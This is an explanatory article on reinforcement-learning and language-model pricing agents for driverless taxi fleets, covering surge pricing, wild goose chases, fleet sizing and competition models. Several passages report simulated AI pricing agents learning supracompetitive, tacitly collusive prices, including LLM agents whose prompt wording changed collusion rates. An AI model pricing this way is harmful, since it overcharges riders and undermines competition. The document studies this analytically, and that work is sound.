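# How self-learning pricing agents set fares for driverless taxi fleets

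## How ride fares are set and how a pricing agent learns

A robotaxi fleet is a group of driverless cars that one operator controls and offers for hire. Riders book through a phone app, as with Uber or Lyft, and the app quotes a fare that can change from minute to minute. A pricing agent is software that sets those fares and adjusts them based on the results. Robotaxis are an unusual case for such software because the company that sets the fares can also own every car.

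A fare can be high for several reasons, which a rider may not be able to tell apart from the price alone. All the cars may be busy, so that only a high fare brings requests down to the number the fleet can serve. The operator may have market power, meaning it faces too little competition to hold its prices down. Rival operators may keep fares up by reacting to one another's prices without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Or the operators may have made an agreement that competition law forbids.

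### The two jobs of a surge fare

Surge pricing means temporarily raising fares when ride requests exceed the cars available. Uber began experimenting with it in 2012, and its defenders have mostly argued that higher fares bring out more drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also raises its fares at peak times, even though it has no drivers to bring out. The journalist David Zipper pointed this out in April 2025 in The Verge's *Surge pricing, the scourge of ridehailing, is evolving for the robotaxi era*. Waymo had around 100 cars in Los Angeles in January 2025, and higher fares would not have added any more.

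Waymo's spokesperson told Zipper that higher prices at busy times "may help reduce demand and keep wait times reasonable". Surge fares have always rationed rides as well as attracting drivers, because some people see the price and stay home, take the bus or wait. Harry Campbell, a former Uber driver who now writes about the industry, accepts this but thinks rationing alone is a poor justification for surge fares. Brad Templeton, a consultant with long experience of self-driving cars, defends rationing by price because a rider who badly needs a trip can still get one by paying more, though he concedes that the method favors the wealthy.

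The economists Castillo and Weyl (2016), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, put both jobs into one model. The number of ride requests depends on how many people open the app, what share of them will pay the fare, and what share will wait as long as the pick-up takes. That is the rationing side. On the recruiting side, the platform keeps a share of each fare and the drivers divide the rest, so a driver's hourly earnings are

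(1 − platform's share) × fare × rides per hour ÷ number of drivers.

People drive for a platform if they can earn more in an hour than that hour is worth to them. If the fare is $20, the platform keeps a quarter, and each driver completes two rides an hour, drivers earn $30 an hour, and anyone who values the hour at $35 stays home. If the fare rises to $30 and drivers still get two rides an hour, they earn $45, and that person starts driving. As more drivers join, each gets fewer rides, and hourly earnings fall until nobody else wants to join. The platform therefore cannot set the fare and the number of cars separately. An operator that owns driverless cars does not face this labor-side constraint. It keeps the fare, pays the running costs and decides how many cars to send out.

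A higher fare can help a fixed fleet complete more rides by turning away some requests. Campbell's objection that Waymo charges more without adding cars also overlooks this. Castillo and Weyl show that when an app immediately sends the nearest free car to every request, too many requests can reduce the number of rides completed. When few cars are idle, the nearest one is far away, so cars spend more time driving to riders. In the simplest geometric model, pick-up time triples when the number of idle cars falls to a ninth. Suppose 100 cars serve trips of 15 minutes. With nine cars idle and pick-ups of five minutes, the other 91 cars each need 20 minutes per ride and complete 273 rides an hour. With one car idle and pick-ups of 15 minutes, the other 99 each need 30 minutes per ride and complete only 198.

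How much of this applies to robotaxis depends on the dispatch rule. Castillo and Weyl note that holding riders in a queue, instead of immediately sending a distant car, might also solve the problem. They estimated that a Manhattan platform barred from surge pricing should charge more than 97 percent of the busiest hour's surge fare all day. That estimate accounts for drivers who stop working when long pick-ups reduce their pay, which would not happen in a driverless fleet, although long pick-ups would still take up its cars' time.

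Besides raising fares, an operator can ration rides by making riders wait or by selling places near the front of the line. Campbell showed Zipper a 24-minute wait for a Waymo in Los Angeles. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* that Waymo introduced an invitation-only subscription in June 2026 that includes priority matching for $29.99 a month.

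The division between platforms with drivers and fleets without them is already blurring. Liedtke (2025) reports in *Uber and Waymo launch driverless ride service in Austin* that Uber's app dispatches Waymo's cars in Austin, while Waymo sells rides through its own app elsewhere. Atlanta works the same way as Austin, and the two cities together have more than 500 such cars, according to Bloomberg figures that Herger (2026) cites in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. In both cities, one company owns the cars and another sells the rides, and their contract determines who controls the fare. The investor Reilly Brennan has suggested going further, with robotaxis covering ordinary demand and surge fares again being used to recruit human drivers at peak times.

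### One fare decision, step by step

An operator could write its fare rules by hand or use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. In *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way for two simulated robotaxi operators sharing a city.

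Time in their simulation moves in steps of three minutes. At each step an agent observes its own idle cars in every region, its cars under way, its queue of riders, its demand in the previous step, and the fares that both operators charged in that step. It does not see the rival's cars or the rival's demand. The agent then picks a number between 0 and 1 for each region, and the fare for a trip starting there is

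fare = 2 × chosen number × historical fare for that trip.

A choice of 0.5 reproduces the historical fare and a choice of 1 doubles it. If a trip used to cost $12 and the agent picks 0.6, the rider sees $14.40. Riders compare that fare with the rival's and with other ways of traveling. Those who accept join a queue and leave it if no car comes within six minutes. The agent also decides where to send its idle cars, which engineers call rebalancing.

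The reward is the operator's own profit in that step, which is the fares from the riders it served minus the costs of driving them and of moving empty cars. A reward of $92 may not be a good result, because a fleet can earn well for three minutes and end up with all its cars in the suburbs. Toft and colleagues handle this with a method called actor-critic, which uses two neural networks per operator. The actor sets fares, and the critic estimates how much profit is still to come from a given situation.

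Say the critic's estimate was $900 before the step and is $850 after it. Future profit counts slightly less than present profit, by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the step was worth $92 + 0.97 × $850 = $916.50, or $16.50 more than the estimate. The update makes the actor a little more likely to pick numbers near 0.6 in similar situations and raises the critic's estimate. If the result had been worse than the estimate, the update would have made 0.6 less likely. The actor assigns probabilities to a range of numbers, and a random draw using those probabilities sets the fare, so training keeps trying fares somewhat higher and lower than the most likely one.

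One surprise of $16.50 is weak evidence, because riders arrive at random, the rival is changing its fares too, and a single profit figure covers every region of the city. Toft and colleagues set training at 150,000 episodes, each a simulated evening peak. Training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to the fares it sets.

Much of the economic research uses an older and simpler method, Q-learning, which keeps its estimates in a table. In the best-known experiment, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, two simulated firms choose among 15 prices and remember only the two prices of the previous period. Each firm's table therefore has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells, one for every price it might charge in every situation. A cell holds an estimate of all the profit that would follow from that choice,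 with later profit counting for less. After each period the firm rewrites one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how much one period's experience counts, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95 in their baseline. The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and it does this less often as training goes on.

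Learning this way is slow. With mid-range settings, the agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down. At one fare change every three minutes, that is almost five years, although prices began to rise much earlier. A real operator would have to train in simulation or use a method that learns more from each ride. Having two learners also creates a theoretical problem. Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learning agent in a stable environment will, under certain conditions, find the best policy. The proof does not apply to two learners, because each is part of the other's environment and changes as it learns.

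Calvano and colleagues point out that firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. The experiments show what this kind of learning can do, but they are weak evidence about the software that sets any particular fare.

### Reward, policy and revealed objective

A pricing agent's "objective" can mean the reward the operator specified, the policy that training produced, or the goal that would best explain the fares. These often differ, so people can't resolve an argument about whether a fleet "intends" to charge high fares until they choose one meaning.

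In both experiments above, the reward is the firm's own profit, with no term for the rival. An operator could choose a different reward, such as rides served or market share, and a regulator with access to the code could see which one it chose.

An agent's pricing policy is not always obvious from its reward. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated an earlier experiment in which language models set prices for two competing firms. The agents received one of two written instructions, which both told them to maximize long-run profit and differed only in emphasis. One stressed avoiding anything that undermines profitability, and the other mentioned exploration and the extra sales that a lower price can bring. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first wording and 29 percent with the second.

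An agent can also learn a policy that doesn't maximize its own reward. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) froze the policies of Q-learning agents that had arrived at high prices and tested the effect of one agent cutting its price. They conclude that the high prices last because the agents never try the price cut that would be profitable. If so, an agent rewarded for its own profit is earning less than it could, and its rival benefits. Calvano and colleagues interpret their own agents' policies as close to optimal, and this disagreement matters a good deal for the law.

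The revealed objective is an inference from behavior. Suppose two fleets compete, and an observer asks what goal would make the first fleet's fares the sensible choice. A convenient family of answers is

own profit + k × rival's profit.

At k = 0 the fleet acts as if only its own profit mattered, as in ordinary competition. At k = 1 it acts as if its rival's profit mattered as much as its own, and two such fleets price like a single monopolist. Values in between describe partial coordination.

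The weight k matters because of the riders who leave. When a fleet raises its fare, it earns more from everyone who stays and loses its margin on everyone who goes. Some of those who go will ride with the rival. At k = 0 they are a pure loss, while at k = 1 the rival's margin on them counts as if the fleet had earned it. For two identical fleets with cars to spare, the best fare satisfies

fare − running cost = A ÷ (1 − k × d),

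where A is the number of rides divided by the number lost per extra dollar of fare, and d is the share of departing riders who switch to the rival. With A at $5 and d at 0.6, the margin is $5 when k = 0 and $12.50 when k = 1. (This holds A and d fixed, which is a simplification, since both change as fares rise.) If d were zero, because everyone who left took the bus, k would make no difference to the fare, and fares would reveal nothing about k.

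The approach is older than pricing software. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) traces it to models in which each firm maximizes its own profit plus a weighted sum of its competitors' profits. Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, applied a model of this general type to American beer. They rejected the hypothesis that brewers had only moved from one competitive outcome to another after the joint venture, and estimated that prices were 6 to 8 percent above the competitive level. The economist Kenneth Corts warned in 1999 that such estimates can mislead when firms behave in ways the model does not include. For example, if firms sustain the full monopoly outcome by threatening one another with price wars, the estimate may differ from the value for full coordination. So k summarizes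 a pattern of fares and does not show that any code or person gives weight to a rival's profit.

### The Nash price, the monopoly price and the collusion index

The ends of the scale correspond to the competitive price, or Nash price, and the monopoly price. At the Nash price, no firm gains by changing its own price while its rivals keep theirs. The monopoly price maximizes the firms' joint profit. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) explains why the two differ. A firm that alone raises or lowers its price from the Nash price loses profit, but if all firms raise their prices together, the wider margin more than makes up for the lost customers. Any price above the Nash price is called supracompetitive.

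The collusion index measures how far prices have moved from one to the other:

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) ÷ (monopoly price − Nash price).

Garra's simulated market, which follows that of Calvano and colleagues, has a production cost of 1, a Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. An average price of 1.70 is 0.227 above the Nash price, and the monopoly price is 0.452 above it, so the index is 0.227 ÷ 0.452, or 0.50. The index is below 0 if the average price is below the Nash price, and above 1 if the average price is above the monopoly price.

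Calvano and colleagues use the same formula with profits in place of prices, and the two versions can give very different values. Solving their demand model for two identical firms at several values of k gives the following results.

| Weight k | Price | Index from prices | Index from profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.473 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.583 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.711 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 1.829 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
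| 1 | 1.925 | 1 | 1 |

As price rises, profit increases quickly at first and then levels off near the monopoly price, so the profit index is higher than the price index everywhere between the two ends of the scale. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit index of 0.85 at their main settings, which would correspond to a price index of about 0.65 if both firms charged one steady price. In this market k is close to the price index, but it may not be if demand is different.

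A fare can be well above cost even when the index is 0. The Nash price in the table is 47 percent above cost because the two products are not perfect substitutes, so each firm has some market power even without colluding. For a robotaxi fleet, the benchmarks also change with the time of day. The Nash fare rises when every car is busy, so comparing a Friday-night fare with a Tuesday-morning benchmark would make a shortage of cars look like collusion.

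### Robotaxi service in late 2026

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. It had about 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas in October 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) and gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla has replaced flat fares with variable ones for its service in Austin (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla introduces dynamic fare pricing for Robotaxi rides in Austin*), and Zoox is competing with Waymo in San Francisco by offering free rides (TechSpot, 2026, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*). Uber's chief executive said the company had driverless cars on its app in seven cities by August and expected as many as 15 by the end of the year (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *‘They've Had Their Fair Share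 of Issues’*).

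## What a fleet charges when it has no drivers to attract

Most cars on Uber's app belong to people who decide each day whether to drive. Having to attract and keep such drivers limits a platform's fares and supply, and this limit is called the labor-side constraint. Drivers must expect to earn enough to log on, and once they have, they can still refuse a trip, wait in another part of town or switch to a rival app. In some cities the law also sets a minimum for their pay. A robotaxi operator doesn't face this constraint, so its fares depend mainly on how many cars it owns, what they cost, how much they drive empty and whether it has competitors.

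### How drivers limit fares, and what replaces them

Higher fares bring out more drivers but raise their pay only briefly. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that drivers' hourly earnings returned to about their old level roughly two months after a fare increase. Riders had shorter waits but were probably still worse off overall. In effect, an hour of driving has a going rate, and a platform has to meet it to keep its drivers.

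Uber offers each trip to the nearest free driver, who has a few seconds to accept before the app tries the next nearest. Drivers also choose where to wait. Castillo (2020), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, estimated from Uber's Houston records how strongly pay influences that choice. If a driver is equally likely to head in any of four directions, a $3 rise in expected hourly earnings in one direction raises the chance of going that way from 25 percent to about 30 percent. A surge in one district can therefore pull drivers out of others. *Surge Pricing and Its Spatial Supply Response* (Besbes, Castro and Lobel, 2020) studies how a platform should set fares across a city when drivers move this way.

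Rival apps draw on the same drivers. Rosaia (2024), in *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, tracked idle cars on two large platforms in New York in the summer of 2019. Drivers switched between apps but were available on both at once for less than 5 percent of their idle time, so the platforms were competing for each driver's next hour. Where a city sets minimum driver pay, as New York does, a platform also loses money on any ride whose fare doesn't cover that pay and the platform's other costs.

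A robotaxi operator avoids all this but takes on decisions that drivers used to make. It must choose in advance how many cars to buy, and it pays for them whether or not they are busy. It must also rebalance the fleet itself. Turan and Alizadeh (2020), in *Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, worked out how empty driving affects the fare. A ride from downtown to a quiet suburb may leave the car with nobody to pick up. In the worst case, it drives back empty and has to recharge at both ends, so that one ride costs the operator as much as a round trip. A ride the other way may cost almost nothing extra, since the car would have made the trip empty anyway.

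In Turan and Alizadeh's model, a monopolist passes on half of any extra cost to riders over the range of fares where requests fall linearly as the fare rises. If the empty return trip from the suburb costs $6, the fare to the suburb goes up by $3.

### Wild goose chases without drivers

An operator with no drivers to pay could simply keep its fares low and let riders wait their turn. The example of 100 cars in the previous section showed how this can backfire when too few cars are idle. Castillo and Weyl call the long pick-ups that result wild goose chases. Their formula for a given number of cars is

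rides per hour = (cars − idle cars) ÷ (trip time + pick-up time),

with both times in hours. Putting idle cars to work makes the top of the fraction larger. It also makes pick-ups longer, and that makes the bottom larger too. At first the extra working cars matter more. Past a certain point the longer pick-ups do, and the fleet completes fewer rides the harder it tries.

In the simplest geometry, the turning point comes when there are half as many idle cars as cars on their way to a rider. For the 100-car fleet, that means ten or eleven idle cars and about 21 on their way. On Manhattan's streets, the ratio is between a quarter and a half.

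On a platform like Uber, drivers who log off because of long pick-ups make the shortage worse. A driverless fleet loses only the capacity taken up by the pick-ups themselves, and there is some evidence of that loss alone. In a 2017 draft, Castillo, Weyl and Dan Knoepfle of Uber examined Uber's Manhattan records from December 2016 to February 2017, comparing half-hour periods with similar numbers of drivers at work. When relatively few drivers were working, completed trips clearly fell once the expected pick-up time passed about five minutes. Wild goose chases were fairly rare, with the ratio of idle cars to cars on their way to a pick-up below a half in 11.4 percent of periods and below a quarter in 1.4 percent.

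Their estimates of the damage from low fares are less useful for driverless fleets. In a model they fitted to Manhattan, a fare 30 percent below the best level reduced total welfare by 41 percent, while a fare 30 percent above it reduced welfare by less than 4 percent. Some of that 41 percent comes from drivers going home, so the loss should be smaller if a driverless fleet charged too little.

The operator could also change how it dispatches cars. It could refuse some requests at busy times, which makes the service unreliable, or match riders only with nearby cars, which leaves people waiting without knowing when a car will come. Product managers at Uber disliked giving up the feature that shows riders their car as soon as they book. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025, the published version) concludes that some changes to matching can prevent wild goose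 chases but that surge pricing performs better. That is a decent argument for surge fares in a driverless fleet, but only as far as needed to keep pick-ups short.

### Who gains from surge pricing

The best estimate of who gains from surge pricing comes from Uber, a platform with drivers. Castillo (2025), the published version of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, compares surge pricing with a uniform price whose overall level Uber chooses. Measured as a share of gross revenue, surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15 percent. Riders gained 3.57 percent, drivers lost 0.98 percent and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50 percent, all on the same measure. Riders at all income levels gained. Among drivers, those who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

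In the 2020 draft, Castillo gives three reasons why riders gain from surge pricing while Uber loses money on it. First, surge pricing shortens waits, and riders value a minute more highly than drivers do because people tend to call a car when they are in a hurry. Second, at busy times it gives rides to the people who will pay most for them. Without it, rides go to whoever is near a free car, and drivers don't much care whom they carry. Third, a platform with a uniform price has to keep it high all day to avoid wild goose chases at rush hour, so surge pricing lets the average fare come down. The riders' gain comes from the shorter waits and the better allocation of rides. Lower average fares save riders money but also lengthen pick-ups, and on balance they leave riders very slightly worse off. Drivers and Uber lose more from the lower fares than the small amount they gain from less wasted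 time.

The first two reasons also apply to robotaxis, but the third depends on what the operator wants. Castillo found in the draft that Uber priced well below the level that would have earned it the most at the time, and about where riders were best off. Castillo's explanation is that Uber cared more about keeping customers than about profit that month. A robotaxi company trying to grow might do the same, but one that wanted its money back sooner might not. Because that company would keep the drivers' share of the fare, it would also bear their share of the loss from lower average fares. Castillo's data come from Houston in the spring of 2017, when Uber had no rival app there, so they don't cover competition between fleets.

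### Running cost, scarcity rent and markup

Surge fares manage demand, as Waymo's spokesperson and other companies like to say, but fleets with different objectives can all use them for this. A public planner who wanted to maximize the value of rides to riders minus the cost of running them would raise fares when there were too few cars, and so would a monopolist interested only in profit. To tell the two apart, one has to compare how much each raises fares, and when.

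A fleet can serve only so many rides an hour. If more people than that would request a ride at a fare equal to the running cost, the planner raises the fare until requests match the fleet's capacity. The scarcity rent is the difference between this clearing fare and the running cost. It is zero if there are enough cars for everyone at running cost.

The monopolist instead weighs what it gains from riders who stay against the margin it loses on those who leave, as in the previous section. With no rival and cars to spare, its profit is highest where

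fare − running cost = rides ÷ rides lost per extra dollar.

If this fare is above the clearing fare, the monopolist charges it and some cars stand idle. If it is below, the fleet could not serve everyone who would ask for a ride, and the monopolist does better by raising the fare to the clearing level. Either way,

fare = running cost + scarcity rent + market-power markup,

where the markup is whatever the monopolist charges beyond what the planner would charge with the same cars. When the fleet is full, it is zero.

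In an example city, people want 1,000 − 20p rides an hour outside the peak if the fare is p dollars. Each ride costs $6 to run and takes up half an hour of a car's time, so a fleet of 300 cars can serve 600 rides an hour. The planner charges $20, the fare at which demand equals that capacity (1,000 − 20 × 20 = 600). The monopolist charges $28, which maximizes (p − 6) × (1,000 − 20p). At that fare it serves 440 rides an hour and would lose 20 of them for each extra dollar, so the right-hand side of the formula is 440 ÷ 20 = $22, which equals the margin of $28 − $6. Those 440 rides need only 220 cars, so the other 80 stand idle.

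Leaving the cars idle raises the monopolist's profit from $8,400 an hour to $9,680. But 160 people an hour miss a ride that was worth $24 to them on average and would have cost $6 to provide. The city loses $2,880 an hour, more than twice what the monopolist gains.

At the peak, demand doubles at every fare, to 2,000 − 40p. With unlimited cars, the monopolist would still charge $28, but 880 people would ask for a ride at that fare and the fleet can carry only 600. Both the planner and the monopolist therefore charge $35, the fare at which demand falls to 600.

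| | Fare | Running cost | Scarcity rent | Market-power markup | Rides an hour | Idle cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak, planner | $20 | $6 | $14 | $0 | 600 | 0 |
| Off-peak, monopolist | $28 | $6 | $14 | $8 | 440 | 80 |
| Peak, either one | $35 | $6 | $29 | $0 | 600 | 0 |

Riders would probably complain most about the $35 peak fare, although market power adds nothing to it with this fleet. The monopolist's fare rises by $7 at the peak and the planner's by $15, because the monopolist was already overcharging in the quiet hours. A larger surge therefore doesn't indicate more market power here.

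This result depends on how peak riders respond to price. If they are late for work and will pay almost anything, a monopolist may hold cars back at the peak too. For example, if peak demand is 1,000 − 10p, a fare of $40 would fill all 300 cars, but the monopolist would charge $53 and leave 65 idle.

Now suppose human drivers serve the same city and supply 600 + 20 × (p − 20) rides an hour. Off-peak, the market still clears at $20 with 600 rides. At the peak, 1,200 people want a ride at $20, but drivers can serve only half of them. Raising the fare to $30 turns away 400 riders and brings out enough drivers for 200 more rides, so the market clears at 800 rides. A fixed fleet can't add rides, so its fare must rise to $35 to turn away 600 riders. A robotaxi surge can therefore be steeper than Uber's even if the operator is no greedier.

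### How many cars to own

So far the number of cars has been fixed, which is reasonable for one evening but not for a year. Suppose an extra car costs $40 for each peak hour, excluding running costs, and earns nothing off-peak because spare cars are already available. Would anyone add to the 300 cars?

One more car allows two more rides an hour at the peak. Riders value those rides at about $35 each, and each costs $6 to provide, so the planner sees a benefit of $58 and buys the car. The monopolist earns the same $58 in margins, but to attract the two extra riders it has to lower the fare by five cents on all 600 rides, which loses it $30. The extra car is worth only $28 to the monopolist, less than the car costs, so it wants a smaller fleet than the planner does.

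The planner keeps buying cars until the fare falls to $26, when it has 480 cars serving 960 rides an hour. The monopolist sells cars until it has 240, which serve 480 rides an hour at $38 each. Off-peak, the planner now has cars to spare and charges only the $6 running cost, while the monopolist still charges $28.

This complicates the accounting in the table. When all 240 of the monopolist's cars are busy, a fare of $38 consists of $6 in running cost and $32 in scarcity rent, with no markup. On the night, no lower fare would match requests to cars. But the monopolist caused the shortage by buying half as many cars as the planner would have, and riders pay $12 more than they would with the planner's fleet. In this city, market power shows up much more in the small fleet and in idle cars off-peak than in the surge.

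Idle cars can also keep pick-ups short. If pick-up times in this city follow the same simple geometry as in the 100-car example, and the trip takes 25 minutes, the 300-car fleet completes the most rides with 17 or 18 cars idle. The planner would keep more than that idle, because riders dislike waiting. So only some of the monopolist's 80 idle cars are there to keep the fare up, and how many depends on how much a shorter wait is worth to riders. This makes idle cars hard to use as evidence of market power. Small fleets are ambiguous too, because an operator may own few cars while it waits for the factory to deliver more or for a permit to run more.

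### When driverless cars reduce profits

Siddiq and Taylor (2022), in *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, show that competition can keep a platform from becoming more profitable when it eliminates driver pay, its largest expense. In their model, competing platforms choose their fares, their wages and the size of their driverless fleets. The outcome depends on what the cars cost and who owns them.

| | Platforms own the cars | Individuals own the cars |
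|---|---|---|
| Platforms' profits fall if the cars are | expensive | cheap |
| Riders and drivers together lose if the cars are | expensive | expensive |
| Total welfare falls if the cars are | expensive | never |

The cutoff between cheap and expensive may differ from row to row. The table shows only the direction of each effect, as reported in *Ride-Hailing Platforms*.

A platform that has already paid for its cars will cut fares to keep them busy. Its rival will cut fares in response, and the lost revenue can exceed the savings on wages. UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren’t Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* quotes Siddiq's description of this result, in which "intensified price competition outweighs the cost benefits". Both platforms can still benefit if the cars are cheap enough.

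When private individuals own the cars, a platform brings them in only as it needs them. Cheap cars then threaten profits, because a rival can call on them at any moment for a price war. Elon Musk has proposed something like this for Tesla, with owners lending out their cars for part of the fare. An owner who can refuse is a little like a driver, so part of the labor-side constraint would return. In Siddiq's view, the partnerships through which Uber and Lyft first planned to offer robotaxis are closer to platform ownership, because someone sets the number of cars before knowing demand.

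Whether riders and drivers gain or lose overall doesn't depend on who owns the driverless cars. If the cars are cheap, there are many of them and fares fall a lot. Riders outnumber drivers, so their large gains outweigh drivers' losses. If the cars are expensive, there are only a few, but they still push down wages, and fares don't fall enough to make up for it.

Competition for drivers also affects fares. Siddiq and Taylor studied this in an earlier draft, in which only one of two platforms has driverless cars, and that platform can also hire drivers. If neither platform had driverless cars, stronger competition for drivers would raise wages and therefore fares. When driverless cars are cheap, stronger competition can instead lower the fares of the platform that owns them. Because labor is expensive, that platform buys more cars and needs fewer drivers, so serving one more rider costs it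 less.

The platform without driverless cars may even benefit from its rival's having them. The rival competes harder for riders, which hurts the platform, but it also hires fewer drivers, which lowers the wage both must pay. Which effect is larger depends on two ratios. One compares how many drivers a platform loses when its rival pays a dollar more with how many it gains by paying a dollar more itself. The other makes the same comparison for riders and fares. If the ratio is 0.6 for drivers and 0.4 for riders, the platform without driverless cars gains, and if the numbers are reversed, it loses. Once the rival hires no drivers, cheaper robotaxis can't lower the wage any further and can only hurt the other platform.

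Neither result is a forecast, partly because the draft leaves out waiting times, which matter a lot to riders. But the draft does suggest that a mixed market, such as the one Uber now operates in, may behave quite differently from one with only robotaxis.

### Two fleets without drivers

Suppose two robotaxi operators share the city of the worked example. Riders take whichever car is cheaper, and each operator chooses its fleet size while taking the other's as given. Each ends up with 160 cars. Together they serve 640 rides an hour at the peak at $34 a ride, which is between the planner's $26 and the monopolist's $38.

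The fare is lower than the monopolist's because each operator ignores the revenue its rival loses when it adds a car. An extra car earns $56 in margins on two more rides, and it still lowers the fare by five cents. The operator that buys it loses those five cents on each of its own 320 rides, or $16 in total, which leaves exactly the $40 that the car costs. The rival loses another $16. If the two agreed to own 120 cars each, they would get the monopoly fare without discussing fares.

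When fleets need drivers, a second fleet might raise fares. Turan and Alizadeh cite earlier work which found that competition between ride-hailing platforms can leave riders worse off where drivers are scarce. They then modeled competition between fully driverless fleets. Each rider in their model values a ride partly for itself and partly according to which company provides it, and an operator pays for every car it uses but faces no fixed limit on their number. They proved that if two companies have the same costs, they charge the same fares in equilibrium, and those fares never exceed a monopolist's as long as no trip in the city is too expensive to serve. How far fares fall below the monopolist's depends on how strongly riders prefer one company over the other. If riders had no preference, undercutting would drive fares down to cost.

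Sen and Ghosh (2023), in *Pricing in Ride-sharing Markets*, model two operators, each with a fixed number of cars, that choose their fare on each route, where to park and which empty cars to move. They point out that an operator may deliberately park cars to create a shortage, which a city could discourage by charging for parking. When one fleet was much smaller and demand was heavier in some places than in others, the smaller operator sometimes stopped serving certain routes. Sen and Ghosh call the result "localized monopolies", and it means that a city with two robotaxi companies may have only one serving a route such as the trip to the airport.

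Their model is a poor guide to how much competition lowers fares, however. For their simulations they assume that an operator's share of riders is

½ × (1 − own fare) × (1 + rival's fare),

with fares measured as a fraction of the price of some other way to travel. The rival's fare changes how many riders an operator gets but not which fare earns it the most. If it has cars to spare, its best fare on a route is halfway between its cost and the price of the alternative, whatever the rival does. Sen and Ghosh's observation that no fare will ever be less than half the price of the alternative follows from this formula, and there's no reason to expect it of a real city.

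*On the Interplay between Self-Driving Cars and Public Transportation* (2021) adds buses and trains. Robotaxis carried between 7.3 and 80.2 percent of trips in the simulated city, depending on fleet sizes. A single operator did well with more than 20,000 cars, since a larger fleet only gave it more options. With two operators, competition limited fleet size, because larger fleets made it fiercer and eventually reduced profits. In the worked example, by contrast, the monopolist has the smallest fleet. The results probably differ because extra cars in the example fill up at the peak, and the operators stop buying well before there are too many. If fleets outgrow demand, the operators compete for riders with cars they have already bought, as in Siddiq and Taylor's model.

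These are all equilibrium models. They solve for fares that neither operator would want to change, but they don't show whether pricing agents that start out knowing nothing would learn to charge those fares.

Splitting a city between two fleets also makes cars travel farther to reach riders, regardless of fares. If two companies each control half of the idle cars, the nearest car on one company's app is on average about 41 percent farther away than it would be with a combined fleet. In New York, Rosaia estimated that this fragmentation wasted 15 percent of drivers' hours, compared with 9 percent for market power. A merger would fix the fragmentation and cut traffic by about 10 percent, but fares would rise and riders would lose $82 million a year. Rosaia found a better outcome if the platforms kept setting their own fares but shared all idle drivers. Traffic then fell by 7.5 percent, total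 welfare rose by $100 million a year and riders paid less.

Human drivers could work for two platforms at once by keeping both apps open, if the apps made it easy. A robotaxi takes requests only from the apps its owner chooses, so sharing it between platforms would need a contract between companies, like the one Waymo and Uber have in Austin and Atlanta. Sharing may matter most while human drivers are still on the road. According to *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (2024), adding driverless cars to a market of human drivers is certain to lower fares, whatever the local conditions, only if one platform dispatches both. Competing robotaxi fleets still charged less than a single fleet in every case.

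## What simulated fleets learn to charge

Pricing agents find their fares by trial and error, so they may not reach the equilibrium fares of the previous section's models. Researchers first studied such agents with one fleet at a time. An early example is *Dynamic Pricing and Fleet Management for Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (2019), in which a single agent chose fares, routes and charging times for electric robotaxis. (Autonomous mobility on demand, or AMoD, is the engineers' name for a robotaxi service.)

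Li (2024), in *Learning joint rebalancing and dynamic pricing policies for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand systems*, trained an agent on data from New York and San Francisco. Setting fares and moving empty cars together worked better than doing either alone, and the trained policies also did well in cities they had not been trained on. An agent that learned only from stored records did about as well as one that learned by trial and error, so a company could avoid experimenting on paying riders. The study simulated only one fleet, so it doesn't show how competition affects fares. Emil Toft and three of Li's co-authors on the 2025 journal version then added a second operator.

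### Two fleets in three cities

Toft and colleagues built their simulation from taxi records. The San Francisco records date from 2008 and the New York records from 2010 to 2013. Each episode covers the hour from 7 to 8 p.m. in 20 three-minute steps. The simulated San Francisco has 374 cars in 10 regions, Washington DC has 1,096 in 18, and southern Manhattan has 650 in 12. One operator controls all the cars in the monopoly runs, and two operators control half each in the duopoly runs.

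The agent described in the first section sets a fare for each region, up to twice the historical fare, and decides what share of its idle cars each region should have. If it has 100 idle cars and assigns 30% of them to downtown, where there are already 18, a separate program finds the cheapest way to send 12 more.

Riders choose between the fleets and some other way of traveling by comparing scores. A robotaxi's score is

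constant − 0.71 × rider's wage × travel time − (average wage ÷ rider's wage) × fare,

and the alternative's score is zero. The chance that a rider picks an option is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so the best option usually wins but not always. Toft and colleagues set the constant so that half of all potential riders take a robotaxi at historical fares.

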